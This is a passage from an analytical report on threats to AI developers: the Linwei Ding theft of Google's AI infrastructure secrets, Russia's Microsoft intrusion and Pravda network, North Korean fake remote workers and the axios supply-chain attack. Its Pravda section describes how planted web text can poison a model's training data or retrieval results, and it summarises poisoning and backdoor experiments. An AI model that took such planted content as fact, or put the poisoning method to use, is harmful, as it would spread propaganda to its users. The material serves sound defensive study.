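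This software matters because a frontier model is too large for any single chip. Engineers divide the work among thousands of chips, which calculate their parts and then exchange results before the next step. If one chip fails or a connection is slow, many of the others have to wait. If a company has 10,000 chips that do useful work 30 per cent of the time, software that raises this to 45 per cent adds as much computing power as 5,000 more chips. A Chinese company may value such software even more, because US export controls limit how many advanced chips it can buy. Since the software would also speed up the training of later models, it can be worth more than the weights of any one model.

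Even with the documents, building a similar supercomputer would have been difficult. Steve Novak, an expert witness for the defence, found it "very implausible" that anyone could replicate all or part of Google's system from the 105 documents. Google's technology is also designed for its own chips. According to a recruiter, one Chinese company worried that Google engineers might struggle elsewhere because Google's infrastructure was so self-contained. Ding and his first Chinese business partner planned to buy Nvidia GPUs, so the material on GPUs and networking was probably more useful to them than the TPU designs.

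### How the files left and who noticed

Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the Notes app on his company MacBook, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to his personal Google Drive. He uploaded 129 files on 21 May 2022, the first day of the alleged theft. By the end of July he had uploaded nearly 600, according to The Wire China.

Google had software to catch this kind of transfer. Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, told the jury that it checked for identifying details, such as a document's author or the internal folder it came from, and that Ding's copying removed them. Google's logs recorded the uploads, but they record about six million uploads and downloads a day. Even if only one in 10,000 looked suspicious, investigators would have 600 cases to check every day.

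In early December 2023, Google's security staff noticed 66 uploaded files. Some contained information about employees, so the staff suspected that Ding was planning to poach colleagues. An investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned him by video on 8 December. Ding denied that he had another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents from his own devices. Fuller closed the case. Google did not search the older logs until three weeks later, when it found hundreds more files. The Justice Department says that Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his personal computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, so he must have done this after signing the statement.

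Ding was in China during the call. He had given his badge to an intern in California and asked her to swipe it from time to time so that he would appear to be at the office. His laptop's internet address showed that he was in China, but Google didn't compare it with his badge record.

Google started its full investigation in late December because someone outside the company, whose identity is not public, reported a presentation that Ding had given in Beijing the month before. Ding was seeking investors for his company, Zhisuan, at an event held by the start-up investor MiraclePlus, and one of his slides proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits Google with detecting the theft, but the trial evidence doesn't support this.

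Google suspended Ding's network access within an hour. The next morning he deleted thousands of PDFs from his laptop before Google locked it. Google referred the case to the FBI on 5 January 2024, and agents searched his home the next day. He had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January.

### What prosecutors had to prove

To prove theft of trade secrets, US prosecutors must show that the information was valuable because it was secret and that its owner took reasonable steps to protect it. They must also show that the defendant took it to benefit someone other than the owner, and knew or intended that this would hurt the owner. The maximum sentence is 10 years per count.

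Economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant stole the secret intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent of one. They don't have to prove that the government asked for the theft or knew of the defendant. Ding had argued in 2025 that the charge required a foreign state to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, but Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this, Courthouse News reported.

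The prosecution's evidence of intent came mostly from Ding's search for money and customers. He cited China's AI policies to investors, applied to a government programme in Shanghai for attracting skilled people, and wrote that he would help China reach an international level of computing power. The Justice Department also said he intended to help two state-controlled entities with a supercomputer and custom AI chips.

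Chhabria found that this evidence came from too late a period to show what Ding intended when he took the secrets, which he uploaded between May 2022 and April 2023. The judge said it suggested that by September to December 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). Chhabria also saw no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to hand secrets to anyone in it.

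A judge can overturn a guilty verdict in this way only if no rational jury could have reached it. If the appeal court thinks Chhabria applied this standard too loosely, it can restore the jury's verdict without a new trial.

After the verdict, Roman Rozhavsky, an assistant director of the FBI, said that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". The jury had found only that Ding intended or knew that his theft would benefit that government, and the judge has since found even this unproven. The talent programme is the closest the case comes to state encouragement on Healey's scale, but Ding applied to it months after the uploads. Unless better evidence emerges, the case is a proven insider theft whose link to a state is unproven.

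The link to the state was stronger in the case of Walter Liew, a Californian consultant who sold the chemical company DuPont's method for making a white pigment to Chinese state-owned companies. In 2014 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison for economic espionage. But prosecutors never convicted Pangang, the state-owned group they accused of buying the secrets. They dropped that case in July 2026 after 15 years, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*.

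Sanctions require less proof than a criminal conviction. On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three MiraclePlus affiliates for their alleged part in the theft or for benefiting from it. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. But The Wire China reports that Ding signed an agreement in November 2023 that gave MiraclePlus 7 per cent of Zhisuan. Both accounts could be true if MiraclePlus never paid for the stake. China's commerce ministry said the country's AI achievements have nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

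### The defence

Ding's lawyers said he had kept notes on self-help books as well as chips since his first day at Google, and wanted to remember what he had learned there. They presented him as a typical Silicon Valley engineer who planned his own company before leaving his employer. They also disputed that the documents were secret and valuable enough to count as trade secrets.

The defense's best argument was that Ding seems to have done very little with the files. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he sent them to anyone or opened them after uploading them. In closing, his lawyer Grant Fondo told the jury that Ding "apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). The record gives this some support. In the spring of 2023, when Ding had already copied most of the material,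 an investor turned down his pitch because it lacked technical detail.

But Ding could be guilty of theft without using what he took, and his other conduct made the innocent explanation hard to believe. Prosecutors said that he set up a fake email account for a Google vice-president to give himself a reference, and that he installed a voice changer the day before MiraclePlus was due to call the supposed vice-president. The jury took less than three hours to convict him. Chhabria upheld the theft convictions.

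At sentencing, the defence asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss. The standard range was zero to six months, but Chhabria went above it and called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Yet Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that in his August ruling he had found it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The descriptions are hard to reconcile unless the judge thought Ding was much better at collecting documents than at planning how to use them.

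### Screening staff by origin

After a case like this, an employer may be tempted to keep people born in China away from its most sensitive work, and the argument for doing so is serious. China's 2017 intelligence law obliges citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Officials can also pressure an engineer's relatives in China, so even an employee with no wish to steal might give in.

The objection is that such screening mostly hurts innocent people. The best-known evidence comes from the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against Chinese economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. The Wire China describes the programme's cases against US academics of Chinese origin as mostly failures. Prosecutors accused Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, of hiding his ties to a Chinese university while he worked on NASA grants, but did not charge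 him with spying. The university dismissed him before a judge acquitted him of every charge in 2021. LexisNexis' *Prof. Anming Hu Acquitted* (2021) reproduces the ruling.

These prosecutions are only indirect evidence about screening by employers. But an employer who screens by origin would make a similar mistake by treating ordinary ties to China as a sign of guilt, and the employee would have no trial in which to respond. Even in Ding's case, Chhabria said in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He later rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent.

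Screening could also backfire, because American AI companies employ many Chinese-born researchers, and those they turn away may go to work for Chinese competitors. A memorised trade secret is still a trade secret, so Ding was only partly right when he told his Chinese business partner, who had asked about confidentiality, that Google's documents were confidential but that knowledge was not once an employee had left. But engineers can legally take their general skill and experience to a new employer, so a company that drives them away gives its rivals much of what it fears losing to theft.

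Origin is also a poor guide to who steals. A check for Chinese origin would not have flagged Anthony Levandowski, who took thousands of files from Google's self-driving car project before joining Uber, an American company. His 18-month sentence was longer than Ding's, and the US Justice Department quotes the judge calling it the biggest trade secret crime he had ever seen. Such a check would also have missed Peter Williams, an Australian executive at the US defence contractor L3Harris, who pleaded guilty in 2025 to stealing trade secrets. He had sold the stolen cyber tools to a Russian broker.

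Ding's behaviour gave him away, and a company can monitor behaviour without considering where employees were born. Google could have blocked uploads from work computers to personal accounts, or sent an alert when anyone uploaded more than 100 files in a day. Software that checks a file's contents would have been harder to evade than software that relies on the file's labels. Comparing badge records with laptop locations would have exposed the trick with the intern, and might also catch North Korean workers hired under false identities. Google could also have limited each engineer to the documents needed for current work. It already did this to some extent, since its system denied Ding access to some files he tried to open in his last days there.

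Such controls slow honest engineers and put all of them under more surveillance. They also can't stop anyone from memorising a design or photographing a screen. They can also be applied unfairly. If investigators look harder at an alert when the employee has a Chinese name, they are screening by origin again. A company can reduce this risk by deciding in advance which alerts lead to an investigation, and by hiding the employee's name until someone has reviewed the evidence.

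## Russia: the break-in at Microsoft and the seeding of training data

In late 2023 and early 2024, Russian hackers had access to the email of senior Microsoft executives for about seven weeks, and they later got into some of the company's source code. Microsoft is central to AI, but the breach isn't known to have included the theft of a model. A network of pro-Russian websites called Pravda publishes millions of articles a year. Hardly anyone reads them, and their purpose may be to supply text to AI models. AI developers and search engines collect the articles, so the network doesn't need to break into their systems.

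### The break-in at Microsoft

The attack began in late November 2023 with a password spray, in which attackers try a few common passwords on many accounts, because trying many passwords on one account would lock it. In its first public statement, on 19 January 2024, Microsoft (2024) said the hackers got into an old account in a test environment and used its permissions to reach employees' mailboxes. The old account had no multi-factor authentication, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Provides Defense Guidance After Nation-State Compromise* (2024), so a correct password was enough.

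Microsoft noticed the break-in on 12 January. Its *Form 8-K* (2024), a filing for investors, states that the company shut the hackers out of the mailboxes on about 13 January. By then the hackers had taken emails and attachments from "a very small percentage" of employee accounts, including those of senior leaders and of cybersecurity and legal staff. Microsoft had more than 200,000 employees, so even one account in a thousand would be more than 200 accounts.

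Microsoft's investigators found that the hackers were at first looking for information about themselves. This is ordinary counter-intelligence and doesn't suggest that AI was their target. Hackers who know how a security company tracks them can change their servers and code.

The group Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard is also known as APT29, one of the two groups that CrowdStrike linked to the 2016 break-in at the Democratic National Committee. Fortune (2024) identifies the hackers as part of the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, and the US and British governments have attributed the group to the SVR since 2021. If they are right, the operation was state-executed on Healey's scale. Microsoft named the group in its January and March statements but gave no evidence for the identification.

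In January, Microsoft also said it had no evidence that the hackers had reached customer environments, production systems, source code or AI systems. Seven weeks later, on 8 March, it reported that the hackers were using information from the stolen emails to get further into the company, and had reached some source code repositories and internal systems. Some of the emails contained "secrets", such as passwords or keys, that customers and Microsoft had sent each other. The hackers also increased their use of some methods, including password sprays, by as much as tenfold between January and February. Fortune reported the next day that Microsoft was still trying to evict them.

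The March update neither repeated nor withdrew the January statement about AI systems, and it did not identify the code the hackers had reached. Source code can contain algorithmic secrets but doesn't normally include a model's weights. It is also unclear whether the stolen email included confidential information about OpenAI. Microsoft was OpenAI's biggest investor and ran the data centres for its models. The intrusion began around the time OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back, a crisis in which Microsoft's leaders were closely involved. Their mailboxes may well have contained such information, but Microsoft's reports don't mention its loss.

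The SVR is the kind of attacker that RAND's highest security level is meant to stop, but it got into Microsoft by guessing the password of an old test account. Multi-factor authentication would probably have stopped this attempt, though the SVR could have tried something else. Microsoft responded by promising to apply its current security standards to its old systems immediately, even where this disrupted its business.

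### The Pravda network

Pravda, also known as Portal Kombat, is a network of websites that copy and translate material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. The sites produce no original journalism. The network started in April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. By early 2025 it had about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries, according to *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). Sadeghi and Blachez wrote the study for NewsGuard, a US company that rates news websites and sells data on false claims to AI developers.

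The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated the output at about 10,000 articles a day, or 3.6 million a year. Few people see them. One of the English-language sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a month, compared with an estimated 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT.

The American Sunlight Project concluded that sites so uninviting to people were probably meant for machines. It called the tactic "LLM grooming", after the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the project's researchers wrote only of a "potential intent" to make chatbots repeat propaganda. Sadeghi and Blachez treat the intent as confirmed. They quote John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, telling a conference there in January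 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". But Dougan was describing his own strategy, and their audit doesn't show that he runs Pravda.

Money may also explain why someone would run websites that have no readers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. A contractor paid per article earns the same whether or not any person or AI system reads it.

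A separate operation provides better evidence of intent. The Ukrainian news site Glavcom summarises a Bloomberg report on 73 leaked documents about the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under US, British and EU sanctions. One project for Germany involved about 200,000 web pages and edits to at least 100 articles a month, partly to "train" six AI platforms. In 2024 the US Justice Department described the agency as part of an influence campaign organised by the Russian government. The documents suggest that a state-linked contractor wanted to influence chatbots, but many of the documents are only proposals, in which contractors tend to promise more than they can deliver.

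Pravda's link to the state is less clear. Viginum, the French agency that exposed the network in 2024, attributed it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, though NewsGuard calls the network "Moscow-based". TigerWeb's owner once worked for a firm that built websites for Crimea's Russian-backed government, but this doesn't show that Moscow ordered or paid for Pravda. The public evidence fits several steps on Healey's scale, from state-ignored to state-ordered.

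### Training and retrieval

A false article can reach a chatbot's users through the model's training or through a web search.

In training, the developer collects text from the web, filters it and adjusts the model's weights to predict it. If a false claim appears often enough, the model may learn it and repeat it without a source, even without an internet connection. The claim can persist until the developer trains the model again. But the attacker has to wait for a new model, often for months, and can't easily tell whether the articles got through the filters.

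In retrieval, the chatbot searches the web before it answers. The model then writes an answer using the user's question and the text of the pages found. Its weights don't change. An article can appear in answers within hours of publication, and it disappears from them once the search engine stops listing the site.

Switching off a chatbot's search function often shows whether it learned a claim in training or retrieved it from the web. If the model still repeats the claim, it probably learned it in training. Dates also help. One chatbot in NewsGuard's audit cited a Pravda article from 20 February 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published its results. Developers don't retrain large models that quickly, so the chatbot almost certainly found the article through a search. Links in an answer usually indicate retrieval, and they make up most of the public evidence that Pravda reaches chatbots.

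Planting text in training data is feasible, though. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. They found comments on 3.4 per cent of the pages they sampled. Text-extraction software kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments, and 5.5 per cent of the pages carrying them then passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying these three rates gives 0.13 per cent of all pages, about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in one large training collection.

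Graf and colleagues then trained small models on text that favoured one company over a competitor, in pairs such as Boeing and Airbus. The planted text was only 0.001 to 0.1 per cent of the training data, but it shifted the models' preferences. Later training to follow instructions removed much of the effect, especially in bigger models. A model with 65 million weights kept about 40 per cent of it, while one with 709 million kept less than 15 per cent. Frontier models are far larger, but their developers train them differently, so the trend may not continue.

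A year of Pravda articles could make up a similar share of a real model's training data. At 500 tokens each, 3.6 million articles would come to 1.8 billion tokens, or 0.012 per cent of DeepSeek V3's 14.8 trillion. This rough estimate assumes that filters remove nothing, not even duplicates. The articles also cover many subjects, whereas all the planted text in each of Graf and colleagues' experiments promoted a single preference.

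The Centrum.cz news report *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, published in Czech, makes the task sound much easier. It cites research by Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute as showing that 250 documents are enough to get information into a model of any size. That experiment planted a backdoor, a rare phrase that made the model produce gibberish. Pravda's claims about Ukraine, unlike an invented trigger phrase, are contradicted by a great deal of ordinary journalism in the training data.

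Developers can exclude Pravda's sites from training data without Russia's agreement. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a model for European languages, describes filtering out the network along with other domains under EU sanctions. Filtering is an incomplete defence, however. Sadeghi and Blachez object that the network keeps adding domains and that the same falsehoods remain on the sites it copies. Links to the network have also spread to Wikipedia, according to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, and few developers would want to exclude Wikipedia.

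### How often chatbots repeat the claims

Sadeghi and Blachez tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Claude, on 15 false claims that Pravda had spread. They asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, as if the claim were true, and in the role of someone trying to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55 per cent of their answers, debunked it in 48.22 per cent and gave no clear response in 18.22 per cent. When NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social, six of the ten presented the nonexistent ban as fact.

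The widely quoted figure of one third is a poor guide to what ordinary users see. Two thirds of the prompts either assumed the falsehood or tried to elicit it, and an answer could count as misinformation even if it urged caution. A chatbot that repeated a claim may also not have got it from Pravda, which takes its material from other sources.

Alyukov and colleagues got a much lower figure in April 2025. They put 13 yes-or-no questions, five of them adapted from NewsGuard's prompts, to four chatbots and repeated each question four times in both Manchester and Bern.

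| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts per chatbot | 45 (neutral, leading and malicious) | 13 (neutral) |
| Total answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated or supported the false claim | 34% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to Pravda | 12% | 8% |

The studies' findings differ much less on how often chatbots link to Pravda than on how often they endorse its claims. Most of the difference in endorsement probably comes from the prompts and the scoring. In Alyukov and colleagues' study, only four of the 34 answers with Pravda links used them to support a false claim. Gemini produced about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, but it never linked to Pravda. The links still weren't harmless. Only one of the other 30 answers with links explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation, and about a third included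 Pravda's stories among "conflicting reports".

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Many news organisations have covered whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, so a search on that question finds good sources. But a search for 13 alleged Pentagon-run weapons laboratories in Armenia finds Pravda, because hardly anyone else has written about them. In the study, all 34 Pravda links came in answers to narrow questions.

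This convincingly explains when the links appear, but it doesn't rule out manipulation. Someone who invents an event also creates a data void, because no honest journalist has written about it yet. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda translates pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately. But a network that publishes 10,000 articles a day will fill many voids without trying to. The study also used only 13 questions, all in English, and the researchers call it preliminary.

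Publicity about a false claim can fill a data void, a lack of reliable sources on a topic. A November 2025 article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) described retesting two of NewsGuard's prompts on ChatGPT and Copilot. Both chatbots rejected the claims and linked to fact-checkers. The article calls this test anecdotal, but if the pattern is general, tests that use well-known falsehoods will understate how often chatbots repeat new ones.

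Measurements from 2026 are inconclusive. Journalists at the German broadcaster NDR found Pravda among the sources for only two of 30 questions, according to Centrum.cz. With so few questions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 22 per cent. The German version of Pravda, at least, seems to be publishing much less than before. NDR counted more than 800,000 articles on it in three years, an average of about 730 a day, but only about 100 a day in June 2026.

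The British think tank Demos found a higher rate for a different Russian source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which the late mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded. Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA. About one in six supported or amplified the foundation's claims, 31 per cent used them without naming their source, and 52 per cent refuted them. These figures show that a smaller outlet with distinctive claims can also get into models' answers, though they don't measure Pravda's influence.

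All these tests use questions that researchers chose, so they can't show how often real users encounter the propaganda. The American Sunlight Project, which coined the term "LLM grooming", estimates in *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* that chatbots give at least 500,000 "Russian-influenced" answers about Ukraine a month in the EU. It multiplied estimates of how many people use chatbots for news, how much they ask about Ukraine and how many prompts they send per visit, then took 18 per cent of the total, the rate that another organisation had found in its own test. The project considers the result conservative because it assumes one visit per person a month. But the estimate could be too high if the test questions attracted Russian sources more often than real ones do. The 18 per cent also isn't specific to Pravda.

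Between October and December 2025, Claude supplied almost 10 per cent of the visits that reached the News Pravda site through links elsewhere, according to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal. So some users receive the links and click on them. On a site with few visitors, however, 10 per cent may be very few people, and the clicks don't show whether Claude had endorsed the articles or warned against them.

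### Russian attempts on the models themselves

Neither the Microsoft intrusion nor the Pravda network is evidence that Russia has tried to steal a frontier model's weights or break into the systems that train one. Russia probably has less to gain from stealing a model than China does, because sanctions make it hard for Russia to buy the chips needed to run one for many users. Russian engineers can download the weights of capable Chinese models for free, and Russian operators can use American models through ordinary accounts until someone notices. InternetUA reports that OpenAI blocked accounts linked to the Russian network Rybar that had used ChatGPT to write material for influence campaigns.

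Moscow can also pressure a developer at home to build a chatbot that promotes the Kremlin's views. Alice, a model from the Russian company Yandex, supported Kremlin propaganda in 86 per cent of its Russian-language answers, according to Centrum.cz.

Even so, a lack of public accusations would be only weak evidence that Russia has stolen no weights. Microsoft, a major security company, took about seven weeks to notice the SVR in its executives' mailboxes. Someone who copies a developer's weights leaves the originals in place, so nothing goes missing. A victim may also keep quiet. Companies listed on US stock exchanges must tell investors about a cyberattack that materially affects the business, but privately held companies have no such duty. OpenAI said nothing publicly about a 2023 break-in to its employees' discussion forum until The New York Times reported it more than a year later. Governments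 may also stay silent to protect their sources.

A lack of public accusations would be stronger evidence against a large Russian campaign to copy models than against a single theft by an intelligence agency. American developers and officials have accused Chinese companies repeatedly and in detail, and they have no obvious reason to spare Russian ones. If they had caught Russians using thousands of false accounts to copy a model, they would probably have said so. An intelligence agency that stole a model could keep the theft secret for years, because it would have no need to sell or release the model.

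## North Korea: false employees and tampered software packages

North Korean workers take remote jobs at foreign companies under false names, and hackers linked to North Korea have planted malicious code in software that other companies download automatically. In March 2026, such code ran inside the system OpenAI uses to sign its Mac apps. Both kinds of operation seem to be mainly for money. There is no public evidence that North Korea has used either to steal the weights of a frontier model.

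### From the application to the payroll

To get hired at a US company, a North Korean worker first needs someone else's identity. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, sold stolen American identities to workers who got jobs at 40 US companies, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme*. When he pleaded guilty, the department said he had managed as many as 871 identities. A judge sentenced him to five years in prison.

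The workers then apply for jobs in bulk. Recorded Future, a security company, found groups that used at least 22 invented identities and sent up to 60 applications a day, according to ITPro's *Fake IT worker schemes are ramping up*. The workers use AI tools to write CVs, create fake photos and get through video interviews. They also pay Americans to stand in for them on camera, in meetings and even for fingerprinting or urine tests, Volz reports in *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream*. In a video that spread online in April, an interviewer tested a suspected North Korean applicant by asking for an insult to Kim Jong-un. The applicant pretended not to understand and ended the call, according to The Korea Times' *Suspected N. Korean IT worker found at S. Korean firm* (2026).

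After hiring the worker, the employer posts a laptop to what it believes is the worker's home. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* describes how Matthew Knoot received such laptops at his home in Nashville, Tennessee. The companies addressed them to "Andrew M.", an American whose identity the conspirators had stolen. Knoot logged in and installed remote desktop software, which a North Korean in China used to do the work. Other helpers attach a KVM switch, which relays keyboard, screen and mouse signals.

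Investigators call a home with many such machines a laptop farm. The location check that would have exposed Linwei Ding does not work against a laptop farm, because Knoot's laptops really were in Nashville.

Helpers also move the wages. Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, two Americans in New Jersey, set up shell companies with bank accounts to make the workers seem to belong to ordinary US businesses. The accounts received millions of dollars from employers, much of which went to people overseas, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. In Knoot's case, the tax authorities received false reports that Andrew M. had earned most of the money.

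| Helper | Period | Employers | Earned by the scheme | Paid to helpers | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matthew Knoot | 2022–2023 | at least 4 | over $250,000 | $15,100 | 18 months |
| Erick Prince | 2020–2024 | over 64 | over $943,000 | $89,000 | 18 months |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | 2021–2024 | over 100 | over $5 million | nearly $700,000, shared with four others | 108 and 92 months |

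These helpers received roughly 6 to 14 per cent of the money. Christina Chapman, who hosted dozens of laptops in Arizona, charged the North Koreans $176,850, according to Fortune (2025), and received a sentence of eight and a half years. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Volz that the arrangement looks like easy cash to helpers at first, but the workers ask more of them once they are "in too deep".

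The employers did get some work for their wages. They often lost more afterwards, when they had to find out what the false employee had accessed or changed. Knoot's victims spent more than $500,000 checking and repairing their systems, twice what they had paid in wages.

### The money and its link to the state

A single job brings in fairly little. The Wang scheme earned about $50,000 per employer and the Prince scheme about $15,000, which helps explain why the workers send so many applications. The Justice Department says North Korea earns hundreds of millions of dollars a year from all these workers combined. US intelligence thinks it probably made far more from cryptocurrency theft, $2 billion in 2025.

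The number of known cases is rising. Fortune (2026) reported that CrowdStrike identified 33 operations in March 2025 and 45 in March 2026, and Meyers later spoke of two new cases a day in September. But these counts are a poor guide to the total, because a security company mostly sees cases among its own customers and finds more when it looks harder.

In September 2026, FBI agents searched more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas and seized about 187 devices. They warned the hosts but arrested none, partly because the FBI wanted to break up the network without waiting for prosecutors to file charges. The following month, South Korean police disclosed their first case of a suspected North Korean worker at a South Korean company.

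In July 2026, 11 countries warned in an alert published by IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, that the workers send their salaries to their "parent North Korean agencies". The FBI estimates that North Korea's government receives 85 to 90 per cent of what they earn, according to Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026). If this is right, the scheme is at least state-ordered on Healey's scale, a much closer link to the state than the "awareness" US agencies allege in the distillation cases.

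The courts have tested only part of this. Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang pleaded guilty, and Kejia Wang had met people in China about the scheme, including a former classmate he knew to be North Korean. The other eight defendants are still at large, so nobody has cross-examined a witness about where the money ended up. Public accounts can leave even the workers' nationality unclear. In October 2026, prosecutors in Ohio charged ten people based in China. Volz calls them North Koreans, while National Law Review's *DOJ Makes Progress in Dismantling N. Korean IT Worker Fraud* (2026) calls them Chinese nationals.

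### Stolen data and ransom demands

Some of the workers steal from their employers, although most seem to want to keep their jobs and theft puts their salaries at risk. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean IT Workers Holding Data Hostage for Extortion, FBI Warns*, the security company Secureworks described a contractor who copied a company's data almost as soon as he started work in mid-2024 and later threatened to publish it unless the company paid. In June 2025, US prosecutors charged four North Koreans with stealing over $900,000 in cryptocurrency from two employers, HR Dive reported.

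Dismissing a false employee can set off extortion. In a January 2025 notice quoted by WaterISAC (2025), the FBI warned that North Korean workers had extorted companies after being discovered. By October 2026 the FBI was also reporting death threats against former managers and their families. A company that finds one of these workers on its payroll therefore has good reason to cut off the person's access before saying anything.

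No frontier AI developer appears among the employers in these cases, but prosecutors rarely name the companies. In the Ohio case, the Justice Department describes the victims only as health care, communications, cyber support, retail and manufacturing businesses.

The closest case involves a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Between January and April 2024, one of the Wangs' overseas partners accessed the company's laptop and files without permission. The stolen data included technical information marked as subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US rules on exporting military technology. The Justice Department doesn't mention a model or its weights, and the files may have been about the equipment rather than the AI. Either way, they could be useful to North Korea's weapons programme.

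AI developers are probably exposed to the scheme anyway. Meyers says the workers apply for whatever job they find online, so a developer that hires remote programmers, or uses a staffing agency that does, will eventually receive their applications. The FBI recommends, among other checks, doing as much of the hiring as possible in person (FBI, 2025). A false employee who was hired could reach the weights only if the developer's internal controls were weak, because a job such as maintaining a website doesn't require access to the weights.

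### The axios package

Axios, unrelated to the news site of the same name, is a free package of JavaScript code for sending requests over the web. Programmers seldom write such routine code themselves. They list the packages they want, and a program called a package manager downloads them from a public registry. The main registry for JavaScript is npm.

Packages often depend on other packages, so a company can run axios without having chosen it. Suppose a shop's website uses a payments package that depends on axios. If the shop's settings accept any new minor version of axios, its next automatic build will download the latest one its maintainers published. Large companies run such builds many times a day, and nobody checks each download. An attacker who controls one maintainer's account can therefore reach thousands of companies without breaking into any of them.

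On 31 March 2026, attackers used the login of axios's lead maintainer to publish two malicious versions of the package, 1.14.1 and 0.30.4. They had impersonated someone, invited him to a fake Slack workspace and a Microsoft Teams meeting, and got malware onto his computer. His account of the deception appears in a mailing-list message from Openwall (2026).

The new versions required a second package, plain-crypto-js, which contained the malicious code. Google's analysis of the attack, *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026), explains that installing the package caused npm to run a script that downloaded a backdoor for Windows, macOS or Linux. The script then tried to delete itself and put a harmless file in its place. The backdoor contacted the attackers' server every 60 seconds for instructions, and could list the computer's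 files and run other programs.

The malicious versions of Axios were available from 00:21 to 03:20 UTC, just under three hours. The first infection came after 89 seconds, according to Hackread's *OpenAI Rotates macOS Certificates Following Axios Supply Chain Breach*. Users who noticed the attack posted warnings, but the attackers deleted them. Datadog Security Labs reported that a second maintainer tried to shut out the stolen account but couldn't, because it had higher permissions than his.

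Axios usually has more than 100 million downloads a week, or about 1.8 million in three hours. Many of those downloads would have been of older versions, so the number of infected machines must have been much smaller, but it could still be very large.

### What happened at OpenAI

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* notes that OpenAI was one of many organisations affected. Nothing suggests that the attackers targeted it specifically. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 10 April 2026 in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise*. Its automated process for signing Mac apps had downloaded and run version 1.14.1 of Axios.

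The process had access to the certificate OpenAI uses to sign ChatGPT Desktop, Atlas and its two Codex apps for programmers. Macs use the signature to check that an app comes from its stated developer. A thief with the certificate could have made a fake ChatGPT app look genuine.

OpenAI concluded that the attackers probably hadn't obtained the certificate, judging by when their code ran and when the process loaded the certificate. It replaced the certificate anyway, published new versions of the apps and told Mac users to update by 8 May. It also worked with Apple to stop anyone from getting new software approved under the old certificate. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had reached user data or the company's intellectual property, or altered its software. These findings are OpenAI's own, though it hired an outside forensics firm.

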